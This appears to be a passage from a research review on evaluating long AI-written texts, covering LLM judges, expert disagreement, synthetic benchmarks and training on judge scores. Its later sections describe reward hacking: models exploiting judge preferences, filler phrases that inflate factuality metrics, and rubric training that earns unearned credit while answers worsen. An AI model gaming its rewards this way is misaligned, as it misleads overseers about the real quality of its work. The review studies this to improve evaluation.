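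On research reports, 17 of the 18 models scored above 85%. This is the best evidence that judges can read a long text carefully enough to answer a specific question about it. The result isn't directly comparable with those from LongJudgeBench, which tested other models, mostly on whether they could rank texts. The criteria were also unusually clear-cut, because Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. They also removed criteria that depended on subjective preference, which are the most important ones in a rubric for good writing.

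In the remaining errors, judges either accepted partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. The three leading judges rarely made the same errors on research reports, where the average overlap was 16%. Combining different judges should therefore correct many of these errors, unlike the shared errors on scripts.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how the evaluator runs it. Putting several criteria into one request saves money and had small, mixed effects on accuracy when judging reports. But on the coding records, every judge became less accurate when it checked four or five criteria at once, often by more than ten points. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

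### When rubric scores depend on the judge

Even when a judge grades most criteria correctly, the ranking of systems can remain uncertain. In *Autorubric*, a paper on software for rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judges grade three research systems on 65 questions with 931 criteria. The questions and criteria came from ResearcherBench, which had graded the same systems with an older judge.

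| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Original judge (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% | 70.3% |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 44.1% |

The two new judges ranked the systems in the same order. The gap between the top two was statistically significant with Claude as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini (p = 0.219). These results are consistent, since the second could still reflect a real but smaller gap. The original judge reversed the top two, by a single point. The cautious conclusion is that Grok's system came last and the order of the other two is uncertain.

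Changing the judge affected the scores more than the ranking. Replacing Claude with Gemini raised the score of OpenAI's system by 15 points, more than twice the gap between the top two systems under either judge. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing items or giving detail. As with LongWeave's news-writing task, the choice of judge mattered more where the question left more room for opinion.

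Other rubrics give more stable rankings. For *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote 12,337 narrow criteria for 649 questions about Chinese law. Four judges ranked 18 models almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of 0.97 to 0.99 between the main judge and each of the others. On 50 of the questions, the main judge agreed with three legal experts on 79% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.59. Its ranking of six models had a tau of 0.80 with the experts' rankings, so on average they disagreed about the order of one or two of the 15 pairs of models.

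Judges' agreement with each other can't be compared directly with their agreement with experts, because the two were measured on different sets of models. The 18 models used to compare judges included four that scored below 18%, and any competent judge would put those at the bottom. The six models that the experts assessed were closer together, so tau would probably be lower even if the judge were just as good.

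### Agreement between judges

If judges often disagree about a criterion, it may be badly worded. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim tested whether fixing the wording helps. They split rubrics into clauses, found the clauses on which five judges disagreed most, and had a language model rewrite them. They gave the model examples on which the judges had disagreed, along with the judges' explanations, but no human scores.

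On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, the rewriting raised the graders' agreement with each other by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works for several graders and for scores with more than two levels. Agreement barely changed when the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses, so the gain depended on which clauses it rewrote. But the graders' agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's tau, showed no clear change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021).

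| Dataset | Change in agreement between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR (conversations) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The two columns use different measures, so only their signs and uncertainty are comparable. Only the SummEval gain met the standards Han and Kim had set in advance for a real effect. They didn't test whether the human-agreement results were close enough to zero to count as no change, but the SummEval interval makes a large improvement unlikely, and the other two datasets show no sign of one.

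Their explanation is persuasive because an ambiguous clause has at least two readings, and a model given no human scores can't determine which one the human annotators used. If it picks the wrong one, the judges will agree with each other on a reading the annotators didn't use. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, then consulting a few human scores or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

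Judges also make simpler errors. For example, one HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked follow-up questions and therefore failed, but then marked the criterion as met. If two judges both made this error, comparing their verdicts would not reveal it.

All of this evidence comes from short texts. It is also relevant to long ones, because evaluators often cite agreement between judges as proof that a benchmark is sound, and that reasoning fails for texts of any length.

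### Where judges match experts

The strongest result in favor of judges comes from finance. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 104 questions that users had sent to a financial research service, along with reports from ten systems on each question. Language models wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria for the reports. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, and three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then judged the same sample of 4,052 cases.

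| Comparison | Average agreement | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst with another | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| A judge with an analyst | 84.8% | 0.69 |

When the three judges were unanimous and the three analysts were too, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. For these criteria, disagreement among the judges was also a useful sign that people would disagree. The analysts split in 60% of cases when the judges split, compared with 17% when the judges were unanimous.

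Luan and colleagues kept a criterion for the final benchmark only if all three judges agreed about it on all ten reports, and 25.5% of criteria passed. A rule this strict should reject most criteria even if the judges are fairly reliable. The judges were unanimous in 85% of the sampled cases, and if their agreement were independent across reports, they would be unanimous on all ten about $0.85^{10}$, or 20%, of the time. The analysts gave their verdicts before this filtering, so the filter didn't inflate the judges' agreement with them.

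The main reservation is that models wrote the criteria after reading the reports, so the criteria may favor points that models recognize easily. An analyst writing from experience might have written more demanding ones. The result shows that judges can apply such criteria as well as analysts do, but not that the criteria capture what makes a financial report good.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* helps explain why studies reach such different conclusions. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges rated each answer on three scales. These are the average correlations between individual raters:

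| Scale | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Task quality measures whether the answer meets requirements that a rater can verify. On that scale, judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement. On the other two scales, which the paper classes as subjective, they reached 58% and 66%, though the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. It is odd to class invented content as subjective, since an invented fact is false. But a judge that can't look up the facts may have to guess, and the human agreement of 0.36 suggests that people often guessed too.

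The study also shows how easily a comparison can make judges look better than they are. An average of several people's scores contains less noise than one person's score, so it is easier to agree with. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of all three people on task quality, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between two people. The judges would have seemed better than human raters only because they were compared with an average. The comparison in finance avoids this problem by pairing individual judges with individual analysts.

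These answers are also not long reports, but the split between checkable and subjective scales matches the results on longer texts, where judges did very well on RuVerBench's explicit criteria and poorly on creative writing.

### What expert disagreement means for a gold standard

All these studies treat human verdicts as the right answer, but experts often disagree with each other. The raters in Krishna and colleagues' study often lacked the knowledge to judge the answers, so more knowledgeable raters might have agreed more. The physicians in HealthBench were qualified and used narrow written criteria, but they still disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

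People sometimes treat agreement between experts as a ceiling, so that no judge could match an expert more than 77.5% of the time. That isn't necessarily true. Suppose a share $p$ of physicians would say that a response meets a criterion. Two random physicians disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random physician with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Two very different situations would then produce the same 22.5% disagreement:

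- In every case, about 13% of physicians take the minority view, perhaps through carelessness. The ideal judge would agree with a random physician 87% of the time.
- Physicians split evenly on 45% of cases and are unanimous on the others. The ideal judge would agree with a random physician only 77.5% of the time.

The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 77.5% and 87% if two physicians graded each case, as was typical. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad responses and split on borderline ones, which suggests that the second situation is closer to the truth. But they measured quality using the same verdicts, so part of that pattern results from how they measured it.

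Raw agreement is also a poor measure here. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always marked it as met would agree with a physician about as often as another physician does. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36 between physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas compared cases by the type of uncertainty in the conversation, which other physicians had labelled separately. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This suggests that benchmark builders should supply missing details, such as the patient's age or current medication, to reduce disagreement. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

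Individual cases, or how a particular physician saw them, accounted for 81.8% of the variation in verdicts. Medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the length of the response predicted little of the variation, so builders can't easily identify contested cases in advance and rewrite them.

Many benchmark builders remove contested cases instead. Peng and colleagues dropped ambiguous criteria, and Han and Kim excluded HealthBench cases on which physicians had tied, which left about 650 of 799. Removing these cases makes the gold standard more consistent and raises the judges' measured agreement with it. But the excluded cases include those on which informed readers want different things from a text, so removing them repeats the compromise that builders make when they narrow a request to make its answer checkable.

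An alternative is to keep every expert's verdict and report results separately for cases where the experts agreed and cases where they split. A judge that contradicts a unanimous panel is probably wrong, but one that agrees with two experts out of three may only reflect the majority's taste. Readers who prefer the third expert's view should be able to see how it would change the ranking.

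## Whether scores on constructed tasks predict real performance

Constructed tasks that a program can score avoid the problems with judges, but someone choosing a model to write reports needs to know whether the scores predict how good its reports will be.

Researchers can test this by running many models on both constructed and realistic tasks and calculating a rank correlation, usually Spearman's. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and $n$ models have no ties, it is

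$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D have a Kendall's tau of 0.67. Models B and C each differ by one place between the rankings, so Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. For a large group of models with bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.8 means that roughly four out of five pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings.

### Long inputs

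Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of this kind in *HELMET*, a benchmark for models that read long inputs. They gave 35 instruction-following models inputs of 128K (about 131,000) tokens and correlated the models' rankings on synthetic tasks with their rankings on more realistic ones, such as summarizing novels and legal cases.

The best-known synthetic task is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must find a sentence hidden in unrelated essays. Its correlation with every realistic task was 0.8 or lower, and no synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8. Harder retrieval tasks, such as one that surrounds the target sentence with similar but misleading ones, correlated more strongly with realistic tasks.

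One cause is saturation, which happens when so many models get full marks that a test can't tell them apart. Most models scored either close to 100% or close to zero on the needle test. If 20 of 35 models all score 100%, the test can't order 190 of the 595 pairs. These are some of the scores at 128K tokens:

| Model | Needle test | Answers from retrieved passages | Ranking passages by relevance | Answers with citations |
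|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Someone who looked only at the needle test would think that Qwen2 7B was as good as GPT-4o and that Gemini was much worse than either.

The best predictors of real performance were scores on questions whose answers the model had to find in retrieved Wikipedia passages. The passages without the answer are also about the question, so they are more distracting than unrelated essays. A program still scores the output by searching it for the known answer. In this case, more realistic materials improved prediction without making the score harder to verify.

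Yen and colleagues call simple synthetic tasks "poor predictors", which seems a little harsh for correlations that approach 0.8. The realistic tasks didn't consistently predict each other either, since answering with citations and learning from many examples both correlated weakly with the other categories. Some of the realistic tasks are also fairly artificial. For instance, the team replaced the category names in the classification tasks with numbers so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew.

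A newer paper, *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026), reports the same weakness in synthetic tasks. It proposes a change to how models represent word positions and compares three versions of one 8-billion-parameter model.

| Task and input length | Standard version | Alternative method | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test, 64K | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Summaries, 64K | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 |
| Needle test with misleading needles, 128K | 54.3 | 63.3 | 59.7 |
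| Answers from retrieved passages, 128K | 53.4 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| Summaries, 128K | 6.3 | 9.3 | 27.9 |

At 64K, versions that differed greatly at summarizing scored about the same on the needle test. At 128K, the harder needle test did separate them, but the alternative method scored higher than CoPE, which was still far ahead on summaries. The alternative method also scored higher on the retrieved-passage questions, which had been the best predictor in HELMET. Three versions of one model are too few for a meaningful correlation, but the results suggest that making a retrieval task harder doesn't necessarily make it predict performance on tasks other than retrieval.

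### Long outputs

Both studies concern long inputs, and HELMET's models mostly date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for long outputs, so the claim that performance on tasks like those in LongProc and LongWeave predicts the quality of ordinary writing is probably untested. Researchers could test it by running 20 or 30 models on either benchmark, having experts rank reports or stories by the same models, and correlating the results.

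*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It presents benchmarks for activities in a US government classification of jobs. For 20 activities, it includes both real requests from public chat logs and synthetic requests from a model playing a worker. Ten models answered the requests, and a judge compared each answer with one from a reference model. The model rankings from real and synthetic requests had an average correlation of 0.67.

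Synthetic requests about those 20 activities had an average correlation of 0.86 with synthetic requests about 20 others. The source of the requests therefore seems to have affected the ranking more than the kind of work did, although the real requests may have produced noisier rankings. A judge scored everything, so the study tests whether synthetic requests can replace real ones but not whether a program can replace a judge.

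*HoWToBench* (2026) compares writing tasks that allow different amounts of freedom. GPT-4o scored 18.8% lower on open-ended writing than on completing a text, but the ranking of models could still be the same on both tasks.

### Allowing for general ability

Even a high correlation can be misleading, because more capable models tend to do better at almost everything. Scores on a constructed task may predict the quality of reports only because both depend on general ability, in which case any other difficult test might predict that quality just as well.

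*TRUEBench* (2025) grades responses to workplace requests as pass or fail, depending on whether they meet the requests' constraints. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.74 with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes for the better of two answers, and at over 0.9 with the rankings from two tests of specialist knowledge and reasoning. The paper treats all three correlations as evidence that the benchmark is reliable, but they also suggest that it measures something closer to knowledge and reasoning than to what people prefer.

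A partial correlation estimates how much of the relationship remains after allowing for a third measure. If $x$ is the constructed task, $y$ is real performance and $z$ is general ability, it is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose scores on a constructed task correlate at 0.74 with people's preferences and at 0.9 with scores on a knowledge test, which correlate at 0.8 with preferences. The partial correlation between the constructed task and preferences, controlling for the knowledge test, is then 0.02/0.26, or about 0.08. Someone who already had the knowledge scores would learn almost nothing more about preferences from the constructed task.

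Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, applied this kind of control when testing whether four well-known common-sense benchmarks predicted how 23 models performed on eight other tasks that need common sense, such as recognizing sarcasm or working out what a character falsely believes. They allowed for each model's size, family, and scores on tests of grammar, science and mathematics. They also fitted a prediction on five model families and tested it on the sixth, because models from one family can resemble each other in ways that inflate a correlation.

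The benchmarks clearly helped to predict performance on only two of the eight tasks: one on false beliefs and one on judging whether a series of physical events is plausible. For the other six, the benefit was smaller, depended on the measure, or was absent. Removing or rewording the benchmarks' faulty questions did not improve the predictions.

These were short multiple-choice tasks, and one of the poorly predicted ones had only 31 questions, so noise may have hidden a real relationship. But a test of whether scores predict performance on long outputs would need the same controls, and most of the correlations reported for synthetic tasks don't have them.

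### Test items written by models

Many synthetic benchmarks now rely on models to write their questions. Benchmark developers usually check whether each question is valid, meaning it follows the guidelines and has a clear answer. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) tested whether that is enough by having GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which is about quantities.

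After several rounds of improving the prompts, about 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the new DROP questions were valid. Sixteen language researchers then compared model-written and human-written items without knowing which was which. When everyone agreed that the model's item was valid, the researchers preferred it more often than the human one in all six categories, although many comparisons were ties.

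The model-written tests were nevertheless easier. These are the scores on items that passed the validity checks:

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
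| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

Gill and colleagues suggest that the model followed the guidelines closely, while people interpreted them more freely and added flair. The researchers in the comparison may have counted these liberties as a flaw, but they also made the questions harder.

The human-written and synthetic versions of CondaQA ranked the models differently, with a correlation of −0.3 between the two rankings. GPT-4o came last on one version and first on the other. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even just for comparing models. Their warning is fair, but the two versions of DROP ranked all five models in the same order. With only five models and fairly small samples, chance could explain some of the difference on CondaQA.

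Other studies also report mixed results. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 between synthetic and human-written questions when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the synthetic ones. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, they were too easy and the correlation was 0.74. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), synthetic questions ranked document retrieval settings fairly well, but not the models that wrote the answers. The paper suggests that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific than human ones, and that GPT-4o, which wrote them, may have had an advantage.

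The highest correlation comes from *SciCoQA* (2026), which tests whether models can spot disagreements between a scientific paper and its code. Scores on real and synthetic disagreements had a correlation of 0.94, though this doesn't control for the models' general ability. Both kinds of item require the same work, which probably explains much of the correlation, whereas finding a hidden sentence has much less in common with summarizing a novel.

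### What passing the checks leaves out

A constructed task can also closely resemble the real one and still miss part of what makes an output good. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, using 160 short-story requests and six models. One request was for a second-person story about an android who believes she is the last human alive. The story had to include the phrase "cold silicon dawn" and end with a particular discovery.

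Each model received every request once with all the requirements together and once with the requirements given one at a time over five to nine turns, revising the story as they arrived. Judges scored how many requirements the final story met and rated its quality from 1 to 5. When the requirements came one at a time, the stories met fewer of them (74% against 85%) and scored lower on structure (2.76 against 3.23).

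In 180 of the 960 pairs, the two stories had met the same share of the requirements. A checklist would score these stories equally, but the ratings still differed:

| Quality | Average advantage of giving all requirements at once |
|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | +0.24 |
| Craft | 0.00 |
| Effectiveness for the genre | −0.13 |
| Characterization | −0.23 |
| Originality | −0.36 |

A model can include the required phrase and ending without preparing the reader for either. The lower rows show that stories written from gradual instructions did better on three qualities that the checklist also missed.

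The evidence has several weaknesses. Judges scored both the requirements and the quality, and two stories can meet the same share of requirements without meeting the same ones. Three people rated 50 pairs and found a similar overall advantage in structure, but they agreed little about individual stories (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.20 for structure and 0.04 for originality). Their results also included stories with unequal checklist scores.

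Stronger evidence comes from software, where automated test results can be compared with human reviewers' judgments of whether the code is usable. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent's code passed all of the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge into its project without changes.

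| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but apparently not that the rest of the work was acceptable. The reviewers estimated that the four passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, while the original developers had taken about 1.3 hours per task. Both projects have unusually strict standards, so other projects might have accepted more of the code.

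A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI submissions for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software problems. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. Even after adjusting for their strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI submissions that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores.

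The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the gap doesn't show that the models couldn't have met the standard. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

### What an imperfect predictor is good for

A constructed test can expose a fault that matters in itself, such as inventing addresses when copying a long table, even if the test score doesn't predict overall quality. Failing a task that nobody needs done, such as writing out each step of an abstract state machine, matters only if it predicts some other failure.

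METR's follow-up suggests that failures can be more informative than passes. Maintainers also reviewed AI submissions for 27 problems where the tests had rejected the code, and found acceptable code for only one. Code that passed had a roughly even chance of being acceptable. The benchmark's builders had screened out tests that would reject valid solutions, so failing a less carefully built set of tests might be a less reliable sign of bad code.

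A correlation of 0.8 is also enough for a developer to use a cheap test to notice that a new version of a model has lost an ability, or to cut 35 candidates to a shortlist. Wan and colleagues found that their synthetic benchmarks predicted scores on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks written by professionals, better than general capability tests did. They estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with over $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

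Choosing between the models on the shortlist is harder, because their scores are closer together. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout, and the shortlisted models have only a fraction $u$ of the original spread in scores, a correlation of $r$ falls to

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the spread of test scores is halved, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.55. The spread is usually narrower among a few leading models, so the correlation across all models overstates how much the test will help a buyer choose among them.

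## What happens when models are trained or tuned on the score

A score can stop predicting real performance once developers train models to raise that score. Suppose a judge gives slightly too much credit to reports that open with a tidy summary. If all models open their reports that way about equally often, the error raises their scores by about the same amount and the ranking is still right. But a model trained on the judge's scores will learn to open every report with a tidy summary, perhaps at the expense of something the judge overlooks.

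In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same request, and a judge or a program scores each one. Researchers call a score used this way a reward. The training method then makes the model more likely to write responses like those with above-average rewards and less likely to write responses like the others. A popular method, GRPO, compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

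$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the best one gets an advantage $A$ of 1.41. If four equally good responses all deserve 0.40, but the judge gives one of them 0.41 for its tidy summary, that response gets an advantage of 1.73. The judge's error of 0.01 therefore pushes the model harder than the real improvement in the first example.

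When a model is trained on a judge's scores, the judge's random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of requests, but the model learns to exploit any consistent preference. Researchers call this reward hacking, although the model doesn't need to intend to cheat. Developers apply a weaker form of the same pressure when they try several versions of a system and keep the one that scores best. If the outputs are long reports, a rising score can come from better reports or from exploiting the judge, and someone has to read the reports closely to tell which.

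### Empty phrases that raised scores

Even without training, text with no useful content could easily raise some scores. For example, copying out the question raised ROUGE-L scores. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) found a similar weakness in newer metrics that check whether a summary agrees with its source.

Researchers derived the phrase "the document discusses" from word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. On four of the six metrics, these phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries. Adding them to real summaries raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting factual errors did. In one case, adding an assertion to a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date raised its score from 0.33 to 0.76.

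The most resistant metric was GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, prompted to rate consistency. The summaries were short, and Ramprasad and Wallace chose the phrases themselves, so the study shows that the metrics had loopholes but not that a model would find them in training.

### Rewarding accurate claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results. They expected a reward for precision alone to encourage very short answers and true but irrelevant claims. In an early experiment, a model had to explain who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

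Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the response and $F$ is the number of those claims that have support, so the first term is roughly precision. The second term rewards detail. The third is meant to keep the response relevant, with $B$ equal to 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count.

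The team first had Llama 3.1 8B imitate good answers to about 3,000 requests, then used reinforcement learning on another 4,000. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per response, so they rebuilt it to take under five seconds. These are averages over six sets of factual requests, with GPT-4o choosing between each trained model's answers and the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Share of comparisons won |
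|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers, which contained more supported claims than the original model's. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, because one true claim scores only 1/2 while nine score 9/10. But GPT-4o usually preferred the original answers. Adding the reward for detail improved both factual measures but made the answers even worse, because the model added general statements that were true but irrelevant. Selecting a model on precision and detail alone would have meant choosing the worst one in the table.

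The relevance reward fixed most of this. Chen and colleagues gave detail no weight when training the model they present as their main result, so that training used only two of the three parts.

It is harder to tell how much of the 23-point gain in precision is real. The final evaluation replaced the fast version of VeriScore with the original, which uses different models, and replaced the training judge with GPT-4o. But both versions of VeriScore count claims in the same way, so a model that learned to make vaguer claims, which are easier to support, would score higher on both. No people checked the answers, because of the cost.

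### Rewards for open-ended writing

Stories and essays have few claims to count, so their rewards have to measure something else. *LongWriter-Zero* averages three rewards after putting them on the same scale. The first is for length. A language model estimates a suitable range for each request, and a program checks the word count against it. The second comes from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of texts. The third checks the format and penalizes repetition.

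On Arena-Write, the team's own set of 100 user requests, this training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's Elo rating from about 200 to over 600. Having the model plan before writing raised it to about 1,200, and extra pretraining on books and reports raised it to 1,447, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 1,343. A version that only imitated long texts, without the extra pretraining, reached 964.

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) trains a writing model with a separate rubric for each request. Qwen3-32B lists 15 to 20 qualities that the text could have, merges them into five to eight, and describes what different scores on each look like. The same model later grades the responses, and the reward is the share of the available points that a response earns. The writing model receives the rubric before it starts, so it has the grading criteria while it writes.

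The 4-billion-parameter version improved from 0.681 to 0.863 on WritingBench. Most of the gain came from imitating good responses with the rubric in view, which raised the score to 0.816. Reinforcement learning on the rubric score added the other 0.047.

Are these better writers, or have they learned the tastes of one family of judges? It helps to compare each evaluation with the reward:

| Model | Evaluation | Who judged | Relation to the reward | Result |
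|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | Arena-Write | Qwen2.5-72B | The writing reward uses the same underlying model | Highest rating |
| LongWriter-Zero | WritingBench | A trained Qwen2.5-7B | Same family | Highest score, 8.69 out of 10 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 200 user requests | GPT-4.1 | Different company | Won over 62% against each of six models |
| Writer-R1 8B | WritingBench | A trained Qwen 7B | Same family and similar criteria | 0.713 to 0.871 |
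| Writer-R1 8B | HelloBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Different company | 0.682 to 0.733 |
| Writer-R1 8B | WritingBench | Four experts | People, with the benchmark's criteria | 0.592 to 0.741 |

The Arena-Write result is weak evidence by itself, because the judge and the reward probably share preferences. GPT-4.1's verdicts are better evidence, and three annotators also preferred LongWriter-Zero to two strong competitors, though they called more ties. Writer-R1 gained about a third as much on HelloBench as on WritingBench. The scales aren't comparable, but we would expect a smaller gain on HelloBench if part of the WritingBench gain came from the resemblance.

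The experts' scores make it unlikely that Writer-R1 only learned to fool a judge. But the experts used the same criteria and scoring rules as the judges, so their scores can't show whether the texts became worse in ways the criteria don't cover.

### Training on rubrics

Three experiments from 2026 tested for that kind of damage, mostly with medical and science questions. The answers are usually shorter than research reports, but the rewards work the same way.

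Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models not used in the training graded the answers on the same rubrics. The team then counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel models.

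With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent improvement was credit it hadn't earned. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion with several parts, when it only implied what was required, or when it merely mentioned the general topic.

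Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the medical model trained with that judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of requests, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

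Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this. About 90% of the available points were for including something, and under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out, because faults are harder to list in advance than facts. However, the comparison without rubrics relies on models' overall judgments.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses physicians' criteria instead. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded it on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. The first is the usual set, with criteria specific to each conversation. The second is a set of consensus criteria about whether the answer gets the main decision right, for instance by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care. A language model applied both sets, and the results are averages over three training runs:

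| Reward | Usual HealthBench score | Score on consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

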